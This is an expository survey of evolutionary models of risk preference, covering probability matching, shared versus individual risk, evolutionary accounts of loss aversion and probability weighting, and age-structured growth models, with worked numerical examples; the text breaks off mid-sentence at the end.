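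Kaplan and Cooper (1984), in *The Evolution of Developmental Plasticity in Reproductive Characteristics*, applied the principle to egg and clutch sizes, using data from amphibians. These sizes can vary so much within a population that the idea of a single best average is hard to defend.

### Brennan and Lo's binary-choice model

Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, worked out when a type should mix its choices and in what proportions. In their model, each individual chooses once in its life between actions a and b. Members of a type choose a with probability f and b with probability 1 − f, and their offspring inherit f. In any generation, everyone who chooses a has x_a offspring and everyone who chooses b has x_b, so all the risk is aggregate.

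If the type is large, a share f of its members chooses a, and its numbers grow by a factor of f x_a + (1 − f) x_b. Its long-run growth rate is therefore

E[ln(f x_a + (1 − f) x_b)],

where E stands for the average over all possible conditions. As f increases, this rate changes with a slope of

E[(x_a − x_b)/(f x_a + (1 − f) x_b)].

The slope falls steadily as f rises, so there is only one best value of f. At f = 0 the slope is E[x_a/x_b] − 1, and at f = 1 it is 1 − E[x_b/x_a]. This gives three cases:

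- if E[x_b/x_a] is 1 or less, every member should choose a
- if E[x_a/x_b] is 1 or less, every member should choose b
- if both averages are above 1, the type should mix

Both averages can be above 1 because large ratios raise an average more than small ones lower it. For the original rabbits, each ratio is 3 in half of all winters and ⅓ in the other half, so both averages are about 1.67.

### When exact matching is best

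Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, give an example with animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Three quarters of generations are sunny, and the rest are rainy. In sunny generations, a nest in the valley produces 3 offspring and heat kills all the young on the plateau. In rainy generations, floods kill all the young in the valley and a nest on the plateau produces 3. If a share f of a type nests in the valley, its growth rate is

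0.75 ln(3f) + 0.25 ln(3(1 − f)).

The slope, 0.75/f − 0.25/(1 − f), is zero when f is 0.75, so the best type matches the probabilities. It multiplies by 2.25 in sunny generations and by 0.75 in rainy ones, so its growth factor is 2.25^0.75 × 0.75^0.25, or about 1.71.

An animal that always nests in the valley averages 2.25 offspring, while one that matches averages 0.75 × 2.25 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 1.875. But the type that always chooses the valley dies out in the first rainy generation. The table includes results from Brennan and Lo's simulation, in which each type started with 10 animals.

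| Share nesting in the valley | Average offspring | Growth factor | Animals after 13 generations | Animals after 25 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.05 | 0.85 | 87 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 462 | 61,131 |
| 75% | 1.875 | 1.71 | 31,149 | 173,996,290 |
| 90% | 2.10 | 1.56 | 435 | 7,203,495 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 0 | 15,943,230 | 0 |

After 13 generations, the type that always chose the valley had about 500 times as many members as the type that matched. The next generation was rainy, and the valley type died out. The chance of 13 sunny generations in a row is only about 2%. The simulation drew the weather separately for each type, so the other types had different weather.

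The best value of f doesn't depend on the number 3, or on the two kinds of generation being equally productive. Suppose a nest on the plateau produced 30 offspring in rainy generations. The plateau would then average 7.5 offspring per nest, against 2.25 in the valley, but the best type would still have 75% of its nests in the valley. Multiplying everyone's offspring in rainy generations by ten adds the same amount to the growth rate of every type that mixes, so it doesn't change which type is best.

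### When the best mix departs from matching

Exact matching is best here because the wrong site leaves no offspring at all. For the general case with two kinds of generation, let p be the probability of the first kind. Let r₁ and r₂ be the offspring from a divided by the offspring from b in the first and second kinds. When mixing is best, Brennan and Lo's formula for the best share choosing a is

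f = p/(1 − r₂) + (1 − p)/(1 − r₁).

If a nest in the wrong site still produces c offspring, while one in the right site produces 3, then r₁ is 3/c and r₂ is c/3. The best share in the valley is then (2.25 − 0.25c)/(3 − c), capped at 100%.

| Offspring from the wrong site | Best share in the valley | Growth factor, best share | Growth factor, exact matching | Growth factor, always the valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
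| 0 | 75% | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.28 | 2.20 | 2.28 |
| 2 | 100% | 2.71 | 2.62 | 2.71 |

Mixing stops being useful when the wrong site produces at least a third as many offspring as the right one. In general, if the two sites mirror each other like this, the threshold is the probability of the less common conditions divided by the probability of the more common ones. Brennan and Lo suggest that such differences in payoffs could explain why experimenters find matching in some situations and not in others.

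Mixing also has no advantage when the risk is idiosyncratic. If each nest has its own weather, the growth factor is 2.25f + 0.75(1 − f), which is highest when every animal chooses the valley. The population then grows by a factor of 2.25 each generation, and after ten generations it is almost 16 times as large as the best type could be under shared weather. Even with 10 animals, the chance that all of them fail in the same generation is about one in a million.

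When luck is partly shared, the type's average number of offspring in each kind of generation determines the best mix. If one nest in six at the wrong site survives by individual luck and produces the full 3 offspring, the wrong site averages 0.5 offspring per nest, and the best share in the valley is 85%.

### Stable differences in place of coin flips

Coin-flipping is harder when the options keep changing, because each new choice needs different odds. Heller and Nehama propose fixed differences in risk aversion, which avoid this problem because each individual applies its own attitude to whatever shared gamble comes up.

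In one of their examples, each individual can either have 1 offspring for certain or take a shared gamble with equal chances of 4 or 0.25. If all members of a type choose alike, its growth factor is 1 with either option. If the bolder half gambles and the more cautious half doesn't, the type averages 2.5 offspring in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones. Its growth factor is then √(2.5 × 0.625), or 1.25, so its numbers grow more than ninefold in ten generations.

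The range of attitudes in their proposal, from the gamble's harmonic mean to its arithmetic mean, follows from the same slopes as in Brennan and Lo's model. Let y be the outcome of the gamble and μ the sure number of offspring. Everyone should gamble if E[μ/y] is 1 or less, which means that μ is no higher than

1/E[1/y],

the harmonic mean, here about 0.47. In the same way, nobody should gamble if E[y/μ] is 1 or less, which means that μ is at least as high as the arithmetic mean, here 2.125.

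Someone with constant relative risk aversion ρ values a gamble at

(E[y^(1−ρ)])^(1/(1−ρ)),

or at its geometric mean if ρ is 1. If the population is spread evenly between a ρ of 0 (the arithmetic mean) and 2 (the harmonic mean), the half with ρ below 1 values this gamble at more than 1 offspring and takes it, which is exactly the best mix. For gambles in general, the match is close but not exact.

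The shape of the spread matters little as long as it is centred on 1. In Heller and Nehama's simulation, a distribution that peaked in the middle fell 0.15% short of the best growth factor, almost the same as the even spread, while distributions skewed towards boldness or caution fell about 0.9% short. The even spread's growth factor is about 2% higher per generation than that of a population in which everyone has a ρ of 1, which makes the population about seven times as large after 100 generations.

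Heller and Nehama also have to explain how the population keeps its mix of cautious people and gamblers, the same problem that arose with the rabbits. They assume that everyone has the same genes for risk aversion, but that these genes have different effects in different people. If children closely inherited their parents' degree of caution, a run of good generations would leave too many gamblers. Evidence of such close inheritance would therefore count against this version of the model.

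Heller and Nehama cite a 2001 study by Martin Halek and Joseph Eisenhauer, who estimated relative risk aversion from life insurance data and found that about 80% of people had values between 0 and 2. Pierre-André Chiappori and Monica Paiella found in 2011 that people's relative risk aversion hardly changes with their wealth, which fits the assumption that each person's level is constant.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the model's range applies to offspring and the data are about money. If offspring increased with the square root of money, the predicted range for money would be 0.5 to 1.5. Life insurance also mostly covers individual risk, and the model predicts that people are neutral towards individual risks to their number of offspring. The data support the model only if people treat individual risks as if they were shared.

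### Matching in the laboratory

*To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021) reports the first experiment designed to test Brennan and Lo's model. Participants guessed 200 times which of two film stars' pictures would appear next. One picture appeared 70% of the time. A correct guess always earned two virtual dollars, but a wrong guess earned nothing for some participants and one virtual dollar for others. If these payoffs were offspring and everyone's luck was shared, the first group should guess the more common picture 70% of the time. The second group should always guess it, because a wrong guess earned half as much as a correct one, which is above the 43% (0.3/0.7) threshold for doing so.

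Among the 75 participants whose data the researchers analysed, the first group switched between the pictures more than the second (p = 0.022), although neither group's behaviour matched the predicted percentages. The first group lost more by guessing wrong, which would usually lead it to switch less, because larger rewards tend to make people choose the better option more often. But the difference appeared only among people who reported using a strategy. This is some evidence against a theory about primitive, automatic behaviour, though only 17 people reported having no strategy.

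The experiment's conditions also differ greatly from the model's. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that each participant's luck was independent, so they have to assume that people applied a habit that evolved for shared risks. Even shared luck would not justify matching in this game, because the payoffs from the 200 guesses are added together. Someone who always guessed the more common picture would be right about 140 times, give or take 6 or 7, and so would face very little risk. The model does not require any individual to switch between pictures either, since a type would do just as well if 70% of its members always guessed one picture and 30% always guessed the other.

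Comparing people with baboons raises further problems for the evolutionary explanation. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, gave both species a choice of two or three shapes, one of which was correct 70% of the time. By the end of 480 choices, 13 of 39 people given two shapes were choosing the best one almost every time, compared with 26 of 39 given three. All the baboons learned to do this in both versions. If natural selection had produced a general habit of matching, people should also match with three shapes, because matching the probabilities is the best mix of choices for any number of options when only the correct choice leaves offspring.

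Brennan and Lo cite reports of probability matching in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates as a sign that it has an ancient origin. Saldana and colleagues point out that monkeys, rats and young children often choose the better option consistently. Their explanation for their own results is that people suspect a random sequence has a hidden pattern and keep testing guesses about it, but give up sooner when three options make the search harder. In earlier experiments, people who matched more closely in random sequences also tended to do better when there was a real pattern to find.

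Pattern search may be common without being the main reason for poor choices. In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 young adults. They estimated that 85% of participants looked for patterns, but that this reduced performance by only 6%, compared with 19% for trying out the worse option and 13% for giving too much weight to recent results. At the extreme, someone who always predicts whatever happened last time will match exactly, predicting a 70% outcome 70% of the time without estimating any probabilities.

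Matching may also come from a mental shortcut. A person who expects about seven heads in ten tosses of a biased coin may predict seven heads and three tails, without asking whether this is the best way to guess. The experiments in *Banking on a Bad Bet* support this explanation, since people matched less often in conditions designed to make them less likely to form or use such expectations.

Researchers disagree about whether people who match know there is a better strategy. In earlier work by Derek Koehler and Greta James, people who had matched could recognize, when asked afterwards, that always choosing the likelier option was better. Barlow, Doan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in three online experiments in which 907 Americans made ten choices in a spinner game and estimated what different strategies would earn. Most people who always chose the likelier outcome knew that this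 paid more than matching, but those who matched expected the two strategies to pay about the same.

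## Evolutionary explanations of loss aversion and prospect theory

Theorists have used natural selection to try to explain several habits that look irrational in the laboratory, including probability matching. Prospect theory describes others. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles. It departs from expected utility theory in three main ways.

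Reference dependence means that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, usually what they already have. Suppose one person receives $1,000, then chooses between a certain gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. A second person receives $2,000, then chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both are choosing between a sure $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but people tend to take the sure amount in the first case and gamble in the second.

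Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. For example, someone who gives losses twice the weight of gains will risk $10 on a coin toss only if they could win at least $20.

Probability weighting means that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Someone might value a 10% chance of $25 at $4, although it is worth $2.50 on average, and a 90% chance of $25 at only $19, although it is worth $22.50.

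An evolutionary theory can explain one of these without explaining the others.

### A threshold for survival

*On the Evolutionary Origin of Prospect Theory Preferences* (McDermott, Fowler and Smirnov, 2008) starts from the energy budget rule, under which hungry animals should gamble. In its model, a forager needs R units of food in total to survive. Its surroundings provide a random amount that it can't control, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It also chooses between a safe food source and a risky one.

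Suppose R is 10, σ is 2 and the random amount is normally distributed. The safe source adds 1 unit for certain, and the risky one adds 2 units or nothing with equal probability.

| Food expected from surroundings | Chance of survival, safe source | Chance of survival, risky source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 93.3% | 90.9% |

The pattern comes from the S-shaped curve that relates expected food to the chance of survival. The forager should gamble below the threshold, where each extra unit of food raises that chance by more than the last, and avoid risk above it, where each extra unit adds less.

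The model has three types. Bold individuals always gamble, meek ones never do, and "prospectors" switch. To find the best point to switch, let the safe source have mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ, and the risky one μᵣ and σᵣ. Adding each to the food from the surroundings and comparing how many standard deviations the totals lie above or below R gives the rule that a prospector should gamble when

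μ < R − μₛ + (μᵣ − μₛ)/(k − 1), where k = √[(σ² + σᵣ²)/(σ² + σₛ²)].

Suppose R is 10 and σ is 3. The safe source adds exactly 2 units, and the risky one adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Then k is 5/3, and the forager should choose the risky source if it expects less than 6.5 units from its surroundings, even though that source yields half as much on average.

Prospectors gain most when food supplies keep moving above and below the threshold. If food is always plentiful, meek individuals do almost as well as prospectors, and they do better than prospectors who sometimes misjudge their situation.

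The model assumes that each individual's luck is independent of everyone else's, and it explains why people might be cautious in good times and gamble in bad ones. But its reference point is the amount of food needed to survive, and most people in experiments are far from that point. The model also doesn't produce loss aversion at this threshold, because equal gains and losses change the chance of survival by the same amount there. An extra standard deviation of food raises it from 50% to 84%, and losing the same amount lowers it to 16%. Losses matter more than equal gains only above the threshold, while gains matter more below it. The foragers use the true probabilities, so the model doesn't produce probability weighting either.

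McDermott and colleagues expect the pattern to be stronger in choices about life and death than in choices about money. They cite a 1997 experiment by Fagley and Miller in which people took more risks with lives than with money. But the participants did so for gains as well as losses, which isn't the switch the model predicts.

### Wealth and the number of offspring

Brennan and Lo derive a similar pattern from how wealth affects reproduction. They assume that more wealth never reduces the number of offspring, that people below a subsistence level have none, and that the number has an upper limit. The curve relating wealth to offspring must then bend upwards somewhere at low wealth and flatten at high wealth.

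Suppose people with 20 units of wealth or less have no offspring, and each 10 units above that adds one offspring, up to a maximum of 4. Someone with 40 units has 2 offspring. The table shows two even gambles, one that can only add to this person's wealth and one that can only reduce it.

| Final wealth | Average | Equally good sure wealth, separate luck | Equally good sure wealth, shared luck |
|---|---|---|---|
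| 40 or 100 | 70 | 50 | 48 |
| 0 or 40 | 20 | 30 | 20 or less |

With separate luck, the person should be cautious about the gain and gamble to avoid the loss, so this switch doesn't depend on shared risk. Shared risk works against gambling over losses, because a single bad toss wipes out the type if everyone takes the second gamble and shares the outcome. The best type can still include some gamblers. For example, if the alternative to the second gamble is a sure 25 units, worth half an offspring, a third of the type should gamble.

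Brennan and Lo call this pattern loss aversion, by which they mean taking more risk over losses than over gains, not giving losses more weight. They illustrate it with hypothetical choices offered to business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most students preferred a sure $240,000 to a 25% chance of $1 million. Almost all preferred a 75% chance of losing $1 million to a sure loss of $750,000. Together, these choices give a 75% chance of losing $760,000 and a 25% chance of gaining $240,000. The opposite choices give a 75% chance of losing $750,000 and a 25% chance of gaining $250,000, which is $10,000 better in either case.

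The students didn't show the pattern with smaller sums, which fits a theory based on total wealth. But the theory also implies that describing the same final wealth as a gain or a loss should make no difference, so it can't explain reference dependence like that in the $1,000 and $2,000 example.

### What shared risk adds

Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *The origin of risk aversion*, use the same kind of binary-choice model and find that caution evolves only when there is aggregate risk. The degree of caution depends on how reproduction varies, so different environments lead to different utility functions.

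An earlier formula of Brennan and Lo shows how close this comes to loss aversion. Suppose everyone can have c offspring for certain or take a shared gamble with equal chances of losing d or gaining u. Half the members of the best type gamble when the gamble's geometric mean equals c, which means that (c − d)(c + u) = c². Solving for u gives

u = cd/(c − d),

so the gain must be c/(c − d) times the loss. With 3 offspring at stake and a possible loss of 1, the gain has to be 1.5. If luck were separate, a gain of 1 would be enough.

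Shared risk makes losses count for much more than equal gains only when the loss is large compared with the total. To make up for a possible loss of half the total, the gain must be twice the loss, but for a possible loss of 1%, it need be only 1% larger than the loss. If offspring were proportional to wealth, someone with $50,000 would need to gain only $10.002 to make up for a possible loss of $10. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, estimated that people gave possible losses of $10 and $15 between 1.5 and almost 2 times the weight of gains. The geometric mean can't explain loss aversion over such small sums unless people treat each bet as if it put a large part of their wealth at risk.

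*Climatic Roots of Loss Aversion* argues that loss aversion evolved when most people lived close to subsistence and a bad harvest could reduce reproduction more than a good one could increase it. People today whose ancestors came from places where climatic shocks hit wide areas at once tend to be more loss averse, while those whose ancestors came from places with more volatile climates tend to give gains and losses equal weight. The first finding is what one would expect from a history of shared risk. Other differences between regions might explain these findings, though the study also uses changes in vulnerability to climate after Columbus, when crops spread between continents. Parents could also have passed on these attitudes through teaching rather than genes.

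### A nervous system tuned to likely outcomes

Another group of theories starts from the limits of perception. Robson compares the brain to a voltmeter, which gives a useful reading only if its range is set close to the voltage being measured. Likewise, an individual that can distinguish only a few levels of reward should set those levels according to the rewards it is likely to encounter.

Robson's earlier example had a single threshold, at the median, that separated good options from bad ones. To make the fewest mistakes with N thresholds, an individual should space them so that an option is equally likely to fall into each of the N + 1 gaps. Two options then fall into the same gap with probability 1/(N + 1). When they do, the individual has to guess and is wrong half the time, so its overall error rate is 1/(2(N + 1)). With nine thresholds, it makes a mistake 5% of the time.

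Under this rule, a mistaken choice between two almost identical meals matters as much as one between a feast and a scrap. In 2009 the economist Nick Netzer asked what happens if selection instead maximizes the expected number of offspring, so that larger mistakes matter more. Let f be the density of outcomes near some value and h the density of thresholds there, so the gaps between thresholds are about 1/h wide. The chance that both options fall into the same gap is then proportional to f²/h. Minimizing the total of these chances for a fixed number of thresholds makes h proportional to f, which is Robson's rule. But if the loss from a mistake also grows in proportion to the width of the gap, the quantity to minimize becomes f²/h², which makes h proportional to f to the power of two thirds.

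Suppose two thirds of meals provide between 8 and 12 units of food, and the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 8 and from 12 to 20. Outcomes are eight times as dense in the middle range as outside it. Putting two thirds of the thresholds in the middle range minimizes mistakes, but putting half of them there maximizes offspring. With half the thresholds in the middle range, if each threshold adds the same amount of pleasure, the difference between 9 and 11 units feels four times as large as the difference between 14 and 16.

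These models explain reference dependence better than the survival models do, because the sensitive range moves when likely outcomes change. Robson cites two experiments that fit this idea:

- Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz recorded neurons in monkeys that liked reward A better than B, and B better than C. Many of the neurons responded more to B than to C when those were the two options, but when the options were A and B, they responded to A as they had to B before.
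- David Zeaman trained rats to run for a small reward and then gave them a large one. They ran faster than rats that had always received the large reward.

If outcomes cluster around what an individual already has, feelings are most sensitive to changes near that point and less sensitive further away in either direction, as in prospect theory. But losses and gains then have equal weight unless small losses are more common than small gains or misjudging them is more harmful. The curve relating feelings to outcomes is designed for choosing the better of two certain rewards, and it affects choices between gambles only if the individual averages its feelings about the possible outcomes.

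*Endogenous Risk Attitudes* (Steiner, Netzer and colleagues, 2021) models gambles directly and derives probability weighting. The decision-maker has a limited number of imprecise measurements to divide among the possible rewards. The best strategy is to perceive typical rewards most sharply and to measure unlikely outcomes more often than their probabilities would suggest. Someone who understands the structure of the gamble can correct for this oversampling, and the distortion vanishes as the measurements become precise, but someone who treats the gamble as simpler than it is can't correct for it. For example, if an outcome with a 10% chance gets 20% of the measurements and the person averages all the measurements, that outcome counts twice as much as it should.

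None of this requires shared risk, but the principal–agent model of pessimistic weighting by Price and Jones, mentioned earlier, does. They give the example of herders in northern Kenya, who could keep only goats or add slower-growing camels. Goat herds grow about three times as fast, but a household with only goats has a 0.4% chance of lasting in the long term, compared with nearly 70% for one with a mixed herd.

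With even odds, the shared gamble on 1 or 5 offspring has a geometric mean of 2.24. An individual that judges gambles by their average number of offspring should therefore be pessimistic and treat the 50% chance of 5 as 31%. It should treat a 90% chance of 5 as 81% and a 10% chance as 4%. People do underweight a 90% chance of a gain, but they overweight a 10% chance. The model therefore explains why people buy insurance against rare disasters but not why they buy lottery tickets.

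### Monkeys that trade

If these habits are ancient, other primates should share them. In 2006 Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos reported that capuchin monkeys do. The monkeys had learned to trade tokens for food and could choose which of two experimenters to trade with. In one test, the first experimenter showed one piece of apple and half the time added another. The second showed two pieces and half the time took one away. Both gave one or two pieces with equal probability, but the monkeys chose the first in about 70% of trades. In another test, both experimenters always gave one piece, but one showed one piece first and the other showed two. The monkeys chose the experimenter who had shown one piece about 80% of the time.

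McDermott and colleagues cite this as evidence that people and monkeys inherited the biases from a common ancestor. But the results are stronger evidence for reference dependence than for loss aversion. A monkey that compares what it gets with what it was shown will prefer the first experimenter in the first test, because an average gain of half a piece is better than an average loss of half a piece. In the second test, it will prefer no change to losing a piece. If gains and losses count equally, the difference between the experimenters is one piece in both tests. Loss aversion would make the preference stronger in the second test, so the evidence for it is the increase from about 70% in the first test to about 80% in the second.

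In 2008, Alan Silberberg and colleagues challenged even the finding of reference dependence. Removing a piece of food delays the handover, and animals prefer to get food sooner. Silberberg's team concluded from three experiments with monkeys and people that this delay could explain the original results without loss aversion.

### The same patterns without risk

Oprea tested whether these anomalies depend on risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes that contained money. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all 100 boxes. A set with $25 in 90 boxes and nothing in the other ten therefore gave a 90% chance of $25 in the lottery version and a certain $22.50 in the mirror version.

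In the main experiment, 184 people valued both versions. They overvalued sets with a few full boxes and undervalued sets with many, whether or not there was any risk. Oprea calculated that this pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and that loss aversion was 80% as strong. Someone showing loss aversion in the mirrors might turn down a set with $14 in half the boxes and −$10 in the other half, even though it pays a certain $2. People who made larger errors in the mirrors also tended to make larger ones in the lotteries (a correlation of 0.68). If an attitude to risk caused the patterns, people should show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, but only 14% of participants did.

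Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, argue that the instructions confused people. Three quarters of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions, and these people chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Banki and colleagues attribute the similarity between lotteries and mirrors to this group. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the result disappears among the other quarter only at the median, and that this quarter's average valuations of the mirrors still deviate in the direction prospect theory describes.

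Both claims can be true if most careful participants valued the mirrors about correctly but some made large errors. Then complexity can produce the patterns in some people, but the claim that it explains almost all of prospect theory is too strong.

"Complexity" also doesn't yet explain much. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, points out that Oprea's paper doesn't discuss how complexity would lead to prospect theory's predictions. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) offers a formal theory in which a lottery's value is its expected utility minus a term that depends on how its probabilities are arranged. If that term can only lower a lottery's value, it can explain why people undervalue a 90% chance of $25, but not why they overvalue a 10% chance of it.

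These results count most against the theories that derive prospect theory from thresholds or shared luck, since a certain $22.50 involves neither. Supporters of those theories could reply that people apply an inherited response to anything that looks like a gamble, and the mirrors were designed to look exactly like lotteries. But Oprea found that changing how participants stated their valuations had about four times as large an effect as removing the risk, which is hard to reconcile with fixed, inherited weights for losses and probabilities.

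Perceptual theories explain the results from the mirrors more easily, because people have to combine the same numbers with or without risk. They don't yet explain why the errors favour small chances of gain and give extra weight to losses. The theories about survival and shared luck apply more naturally to choices in which people could lose much of what they have. The clearest test would use large stakes and compare shared with separate luck, which none of these experiments did.

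## When the gap between aggregate and idiosyncratic risk shrinks or reverses

Comparing attitudes to shared and individual luck can test the theory only if the theory makes a clear prediction. In the basic model, which has large populations and non-overlapping generations, selection always favours more caution about shared risk than about individual risk. Other models change the assumptions about timing, age, inheritance or population size. Some predict a smaller gap or none, and a few predict that selection will favour risk.

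### Births and deaths at any time

In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes let births and deaths happen at any time, not just once per generation. Suppose that age has no effect, so newborns reproduce at the same rate as everyone else. A population's growth rate is then its birth rate minus its death rate. If shared conditions produce a growth rate of g₁ for a total time T₁ and g₂ for a total time T₂, then

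ln [N(T)/N(0)] = g₁T₁ + g₂T₂.

When the whole population shares good and bad spells, its long-run growth rate is the ordinary average of the two rates, weighted by the share of time spent at each. If each individual instead has its own spells, and newborns draw their own luck, the population grows at that same average rate at every moment, by the law of large numbers. Sharing luck therefore doesn't reduce long-run growth. A population that grows by 5% a year in good spells and shrinks by 1% a year in equally common bad ones grows at 2% a year on average, or about 7.4-fold in a century, with either kind of luck.

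Selection then favours the same attitude to both kinds of risk. If the birth rate is proportional to the square root of food, the gamble on 1 or 25 units is worth a sure 9 units whether or not everyone shares the outcome.

Robson and Samuelson showed in 2019 that this does not contradict the basic result. A shared gamble that multiplies a population by 1 or 5 is also a gamble between growth rates of 0 and ln 5, or about 1.61. These rates average 0.805, which is the long-run growth rate. The gamble seems to reduce growth only when compared with a safe option that multiplies the population by 3, the average of 1 and 5. So how much shared risk reduces growth depends on whether a steady supply of food would give a population the average growth factor or the average growth rate.

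With sudden disasters, the gap between aggregate and idiosyncratic risk remains even in continuous time. Suppose that disasters strike a times a year on average, and that a fraction s of those exposed survive each one. If disasters strike individuals independently, they add a(1 − s) to the death rate. If each disaster strikes everyone at once, it multiplies the population by s, which lowers the growth rate by −a ln s, always a larger reduction. The table shows the effect of one disaster per century.

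| Share killed by each disaster | Growth lost per year, separate luck | Growth lost per year, shared luck |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.69% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 4.61% |

In an interview with the Wisconsin School of Business, Robatto gave earthquakes and floods as examples of disasters, and variations in the supply of food and water as examples of risks that act through birth and death rates. By this account, people should fear a shared food shortage no more than a private one, but should still fear a shared flood more than a private one.

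### The effect of growing up

Real newborns take years to mature, and Robson and Samuelson showed that this delay restores part of the gap. Suppose that nobody dies and that everyone has b offspring a year from age M onwards. In a population that grows at rate g, the number of births a years ago was e^(−ga) times the number today. Today's births come from everyone older than M, so

1 = b ∫ e^(−ga) da = b e^(−gM)/g,

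where the integral runs from M upwards. This gives

b = g e^(gM).

This is a simple case of the Euler–Lotka equation, which demographers use to find a population's growth rate from its birth and death rates at each age. If M is zero, g equals b, and shared variation in b does not reduce growth. If M is above zero, g less than doubles when b doubles, because a faster-growing population contains a larger share of children too young to reproduce. An increase in b therefore raises g by less than an equal decrease in b lowers it.

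With maturity at 15 and a steady 0.1 offspring a year, the population grows by 4.8% a year. If fertility instead switches at random between 0.05 and 0.15, and each spell lasts long enough for the mix of ages to settle, the growth rate is 3.1% in bad spells and 6.1% in good ones, an average of 4.6%. A steady fertility of 0.091 would give the same growth rate. The equivalent steady fertility would be 0.1, the arithmetic mean, if luck were separate, and 0.087, the geometric mean, under the logarithmic rule of the basic model.

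Robson and Samuelson measure this with relative risk aversion, which here is 0 if shared risk does no harm and 1 under the logarithmic rule. With maturity at 15 and an average fertility of 0.1, it is 0.66. A constant death rate doesn't change the result, since it lowers growth by the same amount in good and bad spells.

### When shared risk speeds up growth

Shared variation that affects fertility at only one age can be an advantage. Extra fertility at a given age raises growth in proportion to the share of the population that is that age, and faster growth makes a population younger. If good conditions raise the fertility of the young, good spells therefore increase the share of the population that benefits, and bad spells reduce the share that suffers. The opposite happens if good conditions raise the fertility of the old.

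Suppose individuals of every age have 0.05 offspring a year and die at a rate of 3% a year, so the population grows by 2% a year and its average age is 20. Suppose also that shared conditions add or subtract 0.2 expected offspring around a single age.

| Age affected | Growth, good spells | Growth, bad spells | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.64% | 1.43% | 2.04% |
| 40 | 2.13% | 1.86% | 1.996% |

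In this example, small shared risks to fertility at ages below the population average raise growth, while those at ages above it lower growth. Robson and Samuelson extend the argument to income, which in their model affects only fertility during adulthood. They suggest the argument may help explain why older people move their savings out of the stock market, where investors share much of the risk.

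However, the example assumes that individuals can reproduce from birth. If fertility is constant from age 15 to 45, Robson and Samuelson's general formula gives a turning point between the ages of about 14 and 16, depending on growth and mortality. Shared risk to fertility would then be a disadvantage at almost every age at which people can have children. The evidence they cite on savings is also mixed, since one study found that people tended to leave the stock market completely around retirement rather than move out of stocks gradually with age.

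Small shared risks to the death rate at any single age raise growth. If the death rate is always 0.3 a year, 74.1% of individuals survive the year. If it is 0.1 in half of all years and 0.5 in the other half, an average of 75.6% survive. Varying the death rate therefore raises average survival, which increases growth by more than sharing the risk reduces it. This result depends on measuring the risk as a rate. In a two-age example from Robson and Samuelson, shared variation in the probability of survival lowers growth.

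Robatto and Szentes argue in an appendix that shared risk is no disadvantage, whatever the age structure. Robson and Samuelson found that their own formula and Robatto and Szentes's give the same growth rate, and that the disagreement is about which safe alternative to compare the gamble with. Robson and Samuelson compare a gamble on income with its plain average. In their reading, Robatto and Szentes use an average that also takes into account how many people are at the affected age when each outcome occurs. Someone choosing between a gamble and a steady income needs the comparison with the plain average.

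Regular cycles can also reverse the result. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) describes a population whose members reproduce only at age two. Each has 8 surviving offspring if that year is good and none if it is bad, and good and bad years strictly alternate. Individuals who turn two in a good year have offspring who also turn two in a good year, so their line grows eightfold every two years. With 4 offspring each, whatever the year, it would grow only fourfold. If good and bad years came at random, the line would die out the first time it was due to reproduce in a bad year.

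### Shared deaths and impatience

That 2008 paper is mainly about time preference, or how much less people value a reward because it comes later. When all risk is individual, selection favours a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate, because someone who postpones a birth by a year may die first, and everyone else's descendants multiply in the meantime.

This rule seems to predict too much patience. Average population growth was close to zero over most of human history, and Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that annual mortality among hunter-gatherers rises from 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty. But some studies of modern people find discount rates of 12% to 20%.

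Shared deaths can close part of this gap. Suppose that a population would multiply by G each year if nobody died, and that a random fraction S then survives, the same at every age. Its long-run growth rate is

ln G + E[ln S],

where E stands for the average over years. The ages at which people have children affect G but not S. A birth postponed by a year must therefore be replaced by G births to have the same effect on growth, and the discount rate is ln G, the growth rate that the population would have without deaths. If S varies, this is higher than actual growth plus average mortality, because shared deaths reduce growth by more than their average number suggests.

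Robson and Robalino work out an example based partly on birth rates among the Ache. Women have 0.15 daughters a year from age 15 to 45, and nobody dies before 45. The growth factor then solves

1 = 0.15 × (1/G^15 + 1/G^16 + … + 1/G^45),

which gives G = 1.05675 and ln G = 0.055. The discount rate is therefore 5.5%. For long-run growth to be zero, E[ln S] has to be −0.055. Suppose that 2% of people die in a normal year, and that there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that only 3% survive. Then

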